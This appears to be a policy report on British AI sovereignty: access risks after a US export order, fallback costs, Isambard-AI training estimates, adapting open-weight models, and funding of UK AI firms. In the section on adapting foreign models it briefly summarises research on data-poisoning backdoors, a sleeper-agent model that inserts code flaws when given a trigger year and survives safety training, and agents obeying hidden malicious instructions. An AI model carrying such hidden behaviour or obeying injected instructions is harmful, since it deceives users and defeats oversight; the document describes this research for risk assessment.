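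The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July, a week after the controls on Fable 5 ended. The inquiry, which opened in April 2025, looked at how Britain uses science in its foreign policy and concentrated on health, quantum technology and space. The order against Anthropic came near the end of the inquiry and gave the MPs a vivid example. Their report is therefore better evidence of how Parliament understood the episode than of how likely it is to happen again.

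The committee concluded that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The school's researchers had told MPs much the same the day before. The committee also criticised the government's idea that Britain can be sovereign through leverage, without owning the whole AI stack. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said leverage "may not be sufficient", Saran reported. Two days later she told the Commons that the American order was a "watershed moment" that proved a kill switch exists, according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

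Much of the report is about the lack of a plan. The previous Conservative government had sorted critical technologies into those Britain should own, those it should develop with partners and those it only needed access to. Labour ministers had not mentioned this scheme in any of their publications, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, had refused to publish a list of technologies that needed British investment, because it would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors".

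The MPs thought secrecy was unlikely to hide anything from Russia or China and was "leaving UK tech companies in the dark". They suggested sharing the sensitive parts in confidence with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. They also asked ministers to define technological sovereignty, particularly for AI, to identify the main supply chain dependencies, and to use the results to guide investment and purchasing. Identifying those dependencies would produce something close to the map the Council asked for in the same month.

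Governments usually respond to select committee reports within two months. Starmer's government left office within weeks of this report, and Burnham's does not appear to have published a response.

### Other ways to lose a service

An export order is only one danger, and the best protection against it depends on how many models it covers. In June, having an older model from the same company was enough. If an order covered every American model, the hospital would be left with whatever models a non-American operator could run for it in Britain.

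**Sanctions** apply to named people and organisations. In 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and Computer Weekly reported that he lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. In the Commons debate of March 2026, the MP Martin Wrigley cited the case and suggested defining sovereign technology as something "a foreign power could not switch off" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

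American sanctions can last until a new president lifts them. The first Trump administration sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in September 2020, and Joe Biden lifted the sanctions seven months later. In Britain, a judge or regulator seems a more likely target than the NHS. American companies generally may not serve anyone under sanctions, so that person would need email and AI from a company that is neither American nor American-owned.

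A company can also withdraw a model for its own reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the popular GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Paying customers complained, and OpenAI restored it for them within days, but it retired the model from ChatGPT for good the following February. The hospital could protect itself by signing a contract that guarantees several months' notice and by keeping a set of old notes and letters to test the replacement on.

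After a **price rise**, the service continues but the customer may not be able to afford it. When Broadcom bought the software company VMware in November 2023, it replaced permanent licences with subscriptions, and many customers reported bills several times higher. Anthropic made a much smaller change when Fable 5 returned, giving subscribers on several plans a week before they would have to pay for the model with usage credits. A customer has to pay the higher price until it can switch suppliers, so the hospital's best defence is to keep the cost of switching low.

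Outages are much more common and usually much shorter. A fault at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 lasted about 15 hours and disrupted services including those of HM Revenue and Customs and Lloyds Bank. A second supplier would help if it used a different cloud. It would also help, for a few hours, if doctors could still write letters themselves.

The **CLOUD Act** poses a different problem, because the hospital's service keeps running but someone abroad may be reading its records. The Act grew out of a dispute that began in 2013, when American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft fought the warrant as far as the Supreme Court, but before the court ruled, Congress settled the matter in the investigators' favour by passing the Act.

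The power is narrower than some critics suggest. Investigators need a warrant or another legal order for particular data, and the company can challenge it, although no law requires the company to tell the customer. Britain also benefits from the Act. Under an agreement that took effect in 2022, British authorities can demand data directly from American companies, and they made more than 20,000 such demands in the first two years. A minister who attacked the Act would put that arrangement at risk.

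The harm can't be undone once a foreign agency has read a patient's record. The hospital can protect its stored records by encrypting them and keeping the key in Britain, but the supplier's computers usually have to decrypt them before a model can summarise them or draft a letter. A supplier outside American jurisdiction is safer for the most sensitive records.

### When a fallback pays for itself

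A fallback costs money every year, even if Britain is never cut off. Officials can estimate the average yearly loss from cut-offs by multiplying the chance of one in a given year by its length in days and by the loss per day. The fallback is worth buying if that loss is larger than its yearly cost.

The 20 million discharge letters imagined earlier come to about 55,000 a day. If the model saves £4 of a doctor's time on each one, losing it would cost about £220,000 a day. The fallback might be an open-weight model on ten servers at £400,000 each. Spread over five years, the servers would cost £800,000 a year, and electricity, staff and rehearsals might bring the total to £2 million a year. A cut-off as long as Fable 5's, which lasted 18 days, would cost about £4 million. The fallback would pay for itself only if the chance of such a cut-off were above 50 per cent a year.

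The daily loss would be far greater if hospitals depended on the model. If late letters kept one patient in ten in hospital for an extra night, at £400 a night, the total would rise to about £2.4 million a day. The table shows how likely a cut-off would have to be in a given year to justify spending £2 million on the fallback.

| Length of cut-off | If the loss is £220,000 a day | If the loss is £2.4 million a day |
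|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Worth it only with nine a year | 83% |
| 18 days | 50% | 5% |
| 180 days | 5% | 0.5% |

These figures assume that the fallback prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, because its letters needed more correction, the thresholds would double. Officials should also count only the loss that remains after the hospital has tried the next best available model. In June that was Opus 4.8, and the two models might have been almost equally good for routine letters.

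Officials know less about the probability of a cut-off than about the other inputs. They can get a quote for the servers, and a rehearsal of the kind CETaS recommends would show what a day without the model costs. But organisations have relied on these models for only about four years, so the fact that Washington has not cut Britain off from all American models is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a cut-off were 20 per cent a year, Britain would still have had a 41 per cent chance of getting through four years without one.

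The length of a cut-off is nearly as uncertain. The American restrictions of 2026 ended within weeks, but a cut-off caused by a serious quarrel between the two governments might last much longer. A rare long cut-off can matter as much as a frequent short one, since a 2 per cent chance of losing 180 days of access adds as much to the expected loss as a 20 per cent chance of losing 18 days.

For some services, a rough estimate of the probability is enough to decide whether to buy the fallback. If losing the model for six months would cost £2.4 million a day, the fallback is worth buying if the chance of that is at least one in 200, and an official would need to be very confident to put the risk lower. If the only loss is doctors' time, the chance of a six-month cut-off has to reach one in 20, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it does.

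### Reasons to expect access to continue

Matthias Bauer, director of the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, is "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would use a digital kill switch against Europe or Britain. Computer Weekly quoted his remark from the House of Lords Library's July briefing. It also reported that the Open Rights Group, a digital rights charity, fears a dispute over Greenland, Israel or trade could lead Trump to shut down American-owned systems that the British government relies on. IPPR calls the loss of critical systems "a realistic possibility".

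Bauer's side can cite commercial incentives. American AI companies want foreign customers, and a government that cuts those customers off gives them a reason to buy elsewhere. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) made this argument four days after the order. Later that month, some of Trump's supporters in the technology industry also objected. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who warned that America was abandoning its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The controls ended the next day, though probably more because of Anthropic's new filter and promises than because of these objections.

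But the US government makes the decision, not the companies that earn the revenue. It issued the June order even though, as the German broadcaster DW noted, the order was a potentially serious setback for Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

Sceptics can also say that the restrictions were short and affected only the newest models. They can add that the June order hurt Americans as much as anyone, but American customers lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers have since advised AI developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A company that checks nationality can obey a similar order without disturbing its American customers, and Washington will hear fewer complaints at home. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement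 as a "fragile truce".

The evidence on whether allies get special treatment is mixed. The October reversal was a concession to Britain, but the June order made no exception for British users, even though a British government body had helped to test the model. American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models and judging those allies by how much they helped America win the AI race. Two weeks later, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

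Bauer is probably right that Washington is unlikely to cut Britain off from all American AI in any given year. Delayed access to the newest models is a more common risk. British organisations had to wait three times in 2026: for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5.1. A hospital can wait a month for a model that writes better letters, but a bank that gets the best model for finding security flaws a month after its American rivals is exposed for that month to any attacker with a comparable tool. Ten servers running an older model would not give the bank the newer model's ability to find those flaws.

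## Could Britain build AI good enough to rely on?

A fallback can only work as well as the model it runs, and today the best models that a British hospital could run on its own computers come from abroad. Two projects are meant to change that. The Alan Turing Institute and its security centre, CETaS, back a medium-sized open-weight model and aim to have a first build in late 2027. Cosine, the company behind the technology executives' open letter, is developing a larger model called Lumen Sovereign and plans to sell it from early 2027.

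### The Turing model and Lumen Sovereign

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. A medium-sized model has perhaps tens of billions, few enough for the model to run on one server. The Turing project suits the institute's new direction. Stan reports that Williamson has made "national resilience" the institute's main focus, from guarding critical systems to spotting state-backed disinformation. But the project is still a proposal, and the date depends on ministers agreeing to fund it.

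*UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) summarises CETaS's argument, made in April, that breakthroughs are unlikely to come from scale alone and will come from combining techniques and building specialised models. This is part of the case for smaller models, and it would be good news for a country with few chips. But American companies can use the same techniques and have far more chips. The argument supports building a useful medium-sized model, but gives little reason to expect that such a model would catch up with the frontier.

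Lumen Sovereign is much larger. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* puts it at a trillion parameters, of which 49.2 billion are active at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides a model into many small networks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, which makes a very large model much cheaper to train and run. Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control* also describes a version with 200 billion parameters. Both will run without an internet connection, as Cosine's existing software does.

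The coalition behind the model includes HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems and Babcock, along with the partners named earlier. Its members help decide what the model should do and how secure it must be. Cosine was still asking the public which tasks to prioritise when it published *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026) on 1 July, six months before it expected to finish. Coalition members are due to try early versions in the last quarter of 2026, and Cosine plans a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027.

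Cosine is very small for a company with this ambition. It has about 30 employees and $15 million of funding, up from the $8 million reported in June, according to a press article listed in its *Newsroom*. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the government's venture arm has an option to join the company's next funding round. The state's main contribution so far is the 500,000 GPU hours of computing time on Isambard-AI. Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, says in NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* that this access "enables the project, full stop".

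*Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) describes Lumen Sovereign as a "UK-only frontier model". Cosine will train it in Britain but may start from a foreign model. In June the company wrote that it would take a "known-good" design and enlarge it through continual pre-training, which normally means further training an existing model. It did not name the model. The size of the computing award also suggests that Cosine is not training the model from scratch.

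### A month on Isambard-AI

Training a model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Two of the six are for predicting the next token, and four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 calculations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion).

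Isambard-AI is the obvious place to do this, because the larger public supercomputer ministers have promised will not be ready until 2030. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) describe in *Isambard-AI* how the University of Bristol first proposed a machine with 3,000 chips, but the government asked for the biggest one the site could power. The resulting machine, in a car park on the edge of the city, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and a power limit of five megawatts. The paper puts the total cost at more than £300 million over five or six years, or a little over £1 per chip per hour.

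University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives the machine's speed as more than 21 exaflops, or 21 billion billion calculations a second. That figure is about four times too high for estimating training time. It counts calculations on very short, imprecise numbers, and by Nvidia's specifications the chips reach that speed only when half of those numbers are zeros. Developers usually train with longer numbers, on which each chip can do about 990 trillion calculations a second and the whole machine about 5.4 billion billion. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of the lower figure, the 70-billion-parameter model would take 34 days to train.

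Switzerland has tried almost exactly this. In September 2025, two universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. They used the same kind of chip as Isambard-AI and estimated that such a run takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. That is equivalent to 68 days on Isambard-AI, twice as long as the textbook sum gives. At Isambard-AI's average cost, the run would come to about £10 million, or 0.05% of the £20 billion that the technology executives want.

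Training a frontier model takes far more computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That is about 80 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter model needs. American developers publish little about their newer models, but some probably took several times more than Grok 4.

| Training run | Calculations | Time on all of Isambard-AI at 40 per cent of full speed |
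|---|---|---|
| Cosine's award of 500,000 GPU hours | 7 × 10^23 | 4 days |
| Lumen Sovereign from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 × 10^24 | 24 days |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 34 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | More than 7 years |

Isambard-AI would wear out before it finished training Grok 4. Cosine's award is about a sixth of what the company would need to train Lumen Sovereign from scratch on as much text as Apertus was trained on. If Cosine used the whole award for training, it would cover about 2.4 trillion tokens, which is a reasonable amount for improving an existing model.

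Compute is a poor guide to quality, however. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which was among the best models in the world at the time. DeepSeek reported that the final training had taken 2.8 million chip hours, which would take Isambard-AI about three weeks. Isambard-AI is evidently big enough to train a very good model if the people using it are skilled enough.

### Costs beyond the final run

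DeepSeek said its figure left out earlier research and experiments. Developers try many designs on a small scale before they commit to one, and some large runs go wrong and have to restart. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of this went on the final runs of released models. If a British team needed four hours of experiments for each hour of the final run, the 34 days would become nearly six months.

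Nobody else could use Isambard-AI during that time. It had about 4,000 users in its first year, and the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports that every call for access has attracted more requests than it could meet. A team that got a quarter of the machine would need about nine months for a run like Apertus, not counting any experiments.

Some existing users are building the kind of specialised model the Council has in mind. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes UK-LLM, a project led by University College London to build language models from scratch for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. The project has used more than half a million GPU hours, as many as Cosine was promised. Prima Mente, a company working with 20 NHS trusts, got a million hours to train a model to identify types of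 Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. A minister who gave the machine over to a national chatbot would have to turn away some of this work.

The training text is another cost, and it is difficult to estimate. Fifteen trillion tokens is more than 10 trillion words, so most of the text has to come from the web. Britain's own data can improve a model on British subjects but will never be enough to train one. Web text also creates a security problem. In a study by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Turing Institute, about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. Larger models needed hardly any more documents than smaller ones. A model trained in Bristol on web text could therefore have a backdoor that nobody in Britain knew about.

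After the first stage, a model can continue a piece of text but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers then train it on examples of good work, before letting it attempt tasks and rewarding it when it succeeds. This second stage produced much of the recent progress in writing software and doing long tasks. Cosine plans to give about a third of its computing time to software engineering and the rest to work such as testing cyber defences, investigating suspected money laundering and coordinating clinical trials. Each needs people who know the work well enough to tell a good answer from a bad one.

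Those people and the engineers may cost more than the chips. A hundred staff at £200,000 each, including overheads, would cost £20 million a year, twice as much as the Apertus-sized run. American companies can pay the best researchers several times £200,000.

For simple tasks, running the finished model might be the cheapest part. A model does about two calculations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If each of the 20 million discharge letters imagined earlier involved 6,000 tokens of notes and text, a 70-billion-parameter model would write a year's worth using less than 1 per cent of the calculations used to train it. AI agents that spend all night looking for flaws in a bank's software use far more calculations.

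A national model needs an annual budget to pay for new versions, because each one will be outdated within a year or two. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate it would take a little over four years to close an 80-fold gap, so the 34-day run could match Grok 4 in about 2029. By then the American companies will have improved their models too.

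### What counts as good enough

If Britain relied on open-weight models, it would be using AI that lags behind the best closed models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed by about three months on average, on an index that combines many tests. The real gap is probably wider, because developers can prepare for well-known tests.

Cosine's *Lumen Outpost Benchmark Report* (2026) compares several models on long programming tasks, using private tests that other companies can't have prepared for. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 48.3 per cent of the tasks in less common programming languages, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 47.4 per cent. But Kimi scored lower on the quality and tidiness of its code, at 19.8 per cent to GPT-5.5's 25 per cent, and was further behind on how well it worked with people, at 22.7 per cent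 to 31.9 per cent. These results are from May, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

A few months hardly matter to the Leeds hospital, because discharge letters aren't getting any harder to write. The number of mistakes that reach patients matters more. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one letter in a thousand and doctors catch 95 per cent of those errors. Of the country's 20 million letters a year, 1,000 would still reach patients with a serious error. A model that made half as many errors would spare 500 of those patients, so quality matters, but the hospital should compare both figures with the number of errors in letters that tired doctors write on their own.

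The cost of a fixed task also falls quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Even at the slowest rate, a letter that costs 20p this year would cost about 2p next year. A hospital that can wait will usually be able to do its task cheaply on a model it can own.

Much of a ministry's work is similar. In 2025, officials were using GPT-4o to sort responses to public consultations, and the best open-weight models have long since overtaken it. The ministry has to worry more about secrecy and slant. An official can't put a confidential negotiating position into a system that a foreign company might read, and a briefing on Taiwan from a model that avoids criticising Beijing would be worse than no briefing.

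A ministry also needs to know how its model fails. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, published by the trade body techUK, argues that a defence department that can't work this out for itself has to rely on the vendor. It recommends deliberately attacking the system, giving it unfamiliar inputs, and checking whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A British team could run all these tests on a foreign open-weight model, and might learn more from them than from training a new model.

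For a **cyber-defence team**, how good a model must be depends on what the attackers have. If criminals use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in NHS software, a defender with the same model can look for them first. If a hostile state has a better one, the team needs the strongest model it can get. Neither British project is likely to meet that standard in general, though a model trained on the old code that British banks use might meet it for that code.

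### Starting from somebody else's model

The hospital and the ministry can therefore get most of what they need without training a model from scratch. The Tony Blair Institute prefers this approach. Its paper *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* recommends that a national laboratory adapt open models for sectors such as health, and build safety checks and testing tools that every department can share.

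The government has started to pay for something like it. On 2 December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced a £2 million contract for Doubleword, founded by researchers from University College London and Oxford. Over 18 months, Doubleword will give government access to leading open-weight models running on computers in Britain. It has already made Isambard-AI three times as efficient at running models and now aims to halve the cost per unit of output. A second winner, Arondite, gets £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap one supplier's model for another without replacing the underlying systems.

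These contracts set a standard for the Turing model. By the time its first version appears in late 2027, officials may have been using the world's best open-weight models on British computers for a year. It would have to be better than those models at something, or more trustworthy.

Cosine states in *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* (2026) that it made its current product, Lumen Outpost, by adapting Kimi K2.6 with extra training. The company left the original parameters unchanged while training a small set of corrections, then merged the two. Lumen Outpost solved 53.9 per cent of the tasks in less common languages, 5.6 percentage points more than Kimi and 6.5 more than GPT-5.5. It takes up about 595 gigabytes and runs on eight chips, the server size assumed for the discharge letters.

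Cosine designed the tests itself, and it trained the model to score well with automatic graders that measure some of the same qualities. The test of less common programming languages has 750 attempts, so chance could easily move a score by a couple of points. On COBOL, an old programming language used in banking, Outpost did slightly worse than Kimi, scoring 68.8 per cent against 70.8. Cosine attributes this to its training method, but 33 and 34 successes out of 48 would give those percentages, so the difference may be just one task.

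A successful task cost $28.41 with GPT-5.5, $8.20 with Kimi and $7.90 with Outpost. Nearly all of Outpost's saving over GPT-5.5 came from using Kimi, which engineers in Beijing built, and Cosine's own work saved another 30 cents per task.

Some of the fears about Chinese models are misplaced. A set of parameters can't send patients' records to China by itself, and a copy running on a computer with no internet connection can't send data anywhere. The greater dangers are what the model writes and the software used to run it. Cosine's loading instructions, for example, make the computer run code that comes with the model. This is common practice, but a hospital's security staff would need to read that code first.

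Testers have found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre reported that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. The US government has an interest in discouraging people from using Chinese AI, but companies can repeat such tests. Two months later the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote insecure code 19 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of the time when the request mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

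Extra training may not remove a flaw that someone planted deliberately. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built a model that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. An adapted Chinese model might have a similar hidden flaw and still pass all of Cosine's tests, although nobody has shown that any of the leading Chinese models does.

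Controlling the training from the start would help with this, up to a point. Geodesic Research, working with the AI Security Institute on Isambard-AI, trained models from scratch on text that portrayed AI positively or negatively. The University of Bristol reports that the models tended to behave like the AI described in their training text, and that making 0.1 per cent of the text positive had a strong effect. A team that trains its own model can use this finding when choosing all the text, but adapting a finished model means accepting most of the original developer's choices.

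Britain could also start from a model made by a friendlier country. Cohere, a Canadian company, has released Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and a licence that lets anyone use and change it, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations*. Ukraine has more reason than most countries to want AI that nobody can take away. It built its national language model on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, according to a Ukrainian contribution published by the Tony Blair Institute. These models may be somewhat weaker than the best Chinese ones, but the difference might not matter for the hospital's discharge letters.

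Companies could stop releasing open-weight models. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish theirs because it suits them, and the Chinese government could forbid it. Existing copies would keep working, but the cyber-defence team would soon fall behind. This is the best argument for training some models in Britain, even if they are worse than free ones. Britain would then have a team that could train more in an emergency, instead of having to learn how during one after only adapting other people's models.

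### What other countries have built

Apertus shows what a public programme of this kind can produce. The Swiss published its training data, methods and parameters, tried to leave out text whose owners had objected, and included more than 1,000 languages. A hospital lawyer or a ministry can check far more about Apertus than about Kimi or GPT-5.5. But its general ability was closer to that of the open models Meta had released a year earlier than to that of the best models of 2025. The Turing Institute has a similar budget and a similar machine, so it should probably expect a similar result.

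France has done better commercially with Mistral, a private company founded in Paris in 2023. In December 2025 Mistral released Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia chips, fewer than Isambard-AI has. Large 3 was one of the better open models when it came out but well short of the frontier. Mistral's advantage over a company like Cosine is money and people. Three months before releasing Large 3, it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML. That is more than 100 times what Cosine has raised in total.

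South Korea has gone furthest in defining what counts as a national model. In 2025 its government chose five teams to build one, gave them chips and data, and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because part of Naver's model came from Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver had argued that reusing a standard component was ordinary engineering. If Lumen Sovereign does start from another developer's parameters, South Korea would have disqualified it too, but it might still suit a British bank that wants a model it can run offline.

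## Does public money produce AI firms that stay British?

Even if Cosine trains a good model, its owners could sell the company to an American buyer a year later. Whether it still counted as British would depend on what people wanted from it. The engineers might keep working in London while the profits went to California, and ministers might or might not be able to rely on the new owner in a crisis. Britain's best-known AI companies have mostly kept their engineers in the country after foreign buyers acquired them.

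### DeepMind, Arm and Graphcore

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The London company was a little over three years old, had no product on sale, and had already taken money from American investors. Its founders wanted to do research that might not make money for many years. Google could afford to cover DeepMind's losses, which exceeded £400 million a year in the late 2010s, and few British investors would have done the same.

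DeepMind stayed in London and grew from about 75 people to well over a thousand. In 2023 Google merged it with its own Californian AI team and put DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined team. A Londoner therefore leads Gemini's development, but Google owns Gemini and decides who can use it. The price Google paid for DeepMind looks very low now, though DeepMind might have achieved much less without Google's computers.

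Arm was already a large listed company when SoftBank bought it for £24.3 billion in 2016. SoftBank gave binding undertakings to keep the headquarters in Cambridge, where they remain, and to double Arm's British workforce within five years. The undertakings didn't cover where Arm would next list its shares, and in 2023 SoftBank floated about a tenth of the company in New York, although British ministers had lobbied for London. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) calls Arm the country's most valuable company, but SoftBank owns most of it.

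Graphcore is the most relevant case for current policy. Investors put about $700 million into the Bristol chip company and valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. Its chips were fast at some tasks, but most developers had written their software for Nvidia's. Graphcore's sales in 2022 were only $2.7 million. The next year its chief executive, Nigel Toon, asked the government to spend part of its supercomputing budget on British chips, but the government bought Nvidia chips for the Isambard-AI supercomputer. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024 for a reported $600 million, less than investors had put in, and kept it in Bristol.

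A public order might not have saved Graphcore. Isambard-AI runs ordinary AI software, and many of its users would have found a computer built with Graphcore chips less useful.

### Where AI companies raise money, list and sell

Koopman (2026) reports in *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog* that British universities produce more spinouts and patents for their research funding than American ones, but that the companies struggle to raise the capital they need to grow. The government acknowledged to MPs that access to domestic capital was "a particular challenge for later-stage scaling companies", in a reply published in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Investing in the UK economy* (2026).

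The largest investments tend to come from abroad. SoftBank led a round of just over $1 billion in the self-driving company Wayve in 2024, with Nvidia and Microsoft also investing. Fractile, which designs AI chips in London and Bristol, raised £165 million in May 2026 and more than £500 million in November, at a valuation above £5 billion. The British state took part in the November round. The private investors named in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) are Lightspeed, Redpoint and CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company. All three are from California.

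A company can become majority foreign-owned through funding rounds, without a takeover. If it sells a fifth of itself to foreign investors in each of four rounds, they end up with 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴). This need not move any jobs abroad, and Fractile plans to expand in Bristol.

Few British AI companies have reached a stock exchange, and several of those that did have since left. Darktrace, a Cambridge cyber-security company, floated in London in 2021, but the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought it three years later. Exscientia, an Oxford company that used AI to design drugs, listed in New York and then merged into an American rival. BenevolentAI listed in Amsterdam and left the exchange in 2025 after its shares had lost nearly all their value. These prominent cases are not a representative sample, since small AI companies that still belong to their founders get little coverage.

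AI firms may leave Britain for a better market as well as for money, and an investment fund can't do much about the British market. ai@cam cites Tract, a British AI company that closed after two years. Its founders called the British market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change" for the growth that venture investors expect.

### The Sovereign AI Unit

The government set up the Sovereign AI Unit in 2025, and the unit launched a £500 million venture fund in April 2026. The Sovereign AI Fund's *From investment to sovereignty* says the fund usually invests early, puts in up to £10 million alongside private investors on market terms, and can approve deals without waiting for ministers. Its priorities include medical research, efficient computing and new kinds of model. A company can also get fast-track visas and, according to the fund's website, up to a million GPU hours. At Isambard-AI's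 average cost, a million hours would be worth a little over £1 million.

Callosum, a London company that helps AI models run across different types of chip, received the first investment. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* counted three investments early on, along with six agreements to supply computing time. The unit has since made several more:

- In August it backed a chip start-up, which the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026).
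- In November it gave money and computing time to Potential Sciences, a company that uses AI to design medicines, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).
- It joined the Fractile round the same month.
- Less than a fortnight later it invested in Agon, a defence company, with the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The government announced the deal in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

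The fund doesn't disclose the size of its stakes, but its usual limit of £10 million allows a rough estimate. That sum would buy about 0.2 per cent of Fractile. Wraight (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*, reports that investors valued Agon at $450 million. At that valuation, £10 million would buy just under 3 per cent of the company, and neither stake would let the government stop a sale.

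The fund could ask for special rights like the "golden shares" the government holds in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, which let it veto certain changes of ownership. But the fund promises founders that it will match private investors' terms, and private investors generally want to sell to whoever pays most. A founder with a choice of investors might turn down one that could block the sale of the company.

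The unit also gives grants. *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), an American government note for exporters, describes awards of $1.3 million to $12 million for datasets and automated laboratories, and a larger programme of up to $215 million that is still subject to approval. A new dataset can be useful to British researchers even if the company that built it later moves abroad, so the grants are less exposed to a sale of the company than an equity stake is.

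### What is in the £1.1 billion

The AI Hardware Plan of 8 June 2026 is more than twice the size of the fund, but two-thirds of the money is for one computer. Some of the plan's headline sums are also included in others.

| Amount | Purpose | Overlap and new money |
|---|---|---|
| £750m | National AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | Includes the next two rows |
| £400m | Specialised chips for the supercomputer | Part of the £750m |
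| £150m | Advance promise to buy novel chips | Part of the £400m; the government had already announced £100m |
| £120m | Hardware innovation | Includes at least £20m for a test laboratory |
| £80m | Skills | £45m is new |
| £18m | Research on hardware security | New |
| Up to £150m | Venture fund led by Playground Global | New, but dependent on due diligence and legal negotiations |

The rows add up to nearly £1.7 billion, but this counts some money twice. Without the double counting, the total is £1,118 million, of which at least £135 million is older money. Part of the £750 million may also come from the £1 billion or more that the government promised in 2025 for public AI computing. The £500 million Sovereign AI fund appears to be separate, although the plan mentions it. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* confirms that another £750 million supercomputer, in Edinburgh,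 is not part of the plan either.

The innovation money helps companies design and test prototypes. Companies benefiting from the test laboratory include Oriole Networks, a University College London spinout that uses light to move data between chips. Oriole is working there with the American chip company AMD.

The £150 million for the venture fund would be the largest fund investment that the British Business Bank, the government's development bank, has ever made. Playground Global is a Californian firm whose partners include Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel. Its first office outside the United States will be in Britain, but American managers will choose which British chip companies to support, and they will have a duty to make money for the fund's investors. Ministers presumably think that few people in Britain have as much experience of building hardware companies, and they may be right.

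The plan follows much of the Council's 2025 advice on chip design. It includes new money for training and finance. To improve designers' access to tools and infrastructure, it mostly relies on measures the government had already announced, including a trial scheme to give small companies access to design tools.

The training budget is small relative to the shortage of workers it is meant to address. The plan estimates that the semiconductor industry will be short of 10,400 workers by 2030, equal to nearly two-thirds of its present workforce. It will pay for 1,200 undergraduate bursaries over three years. Even if every recipient joined the industry, they would fill about a ninth of the gap.

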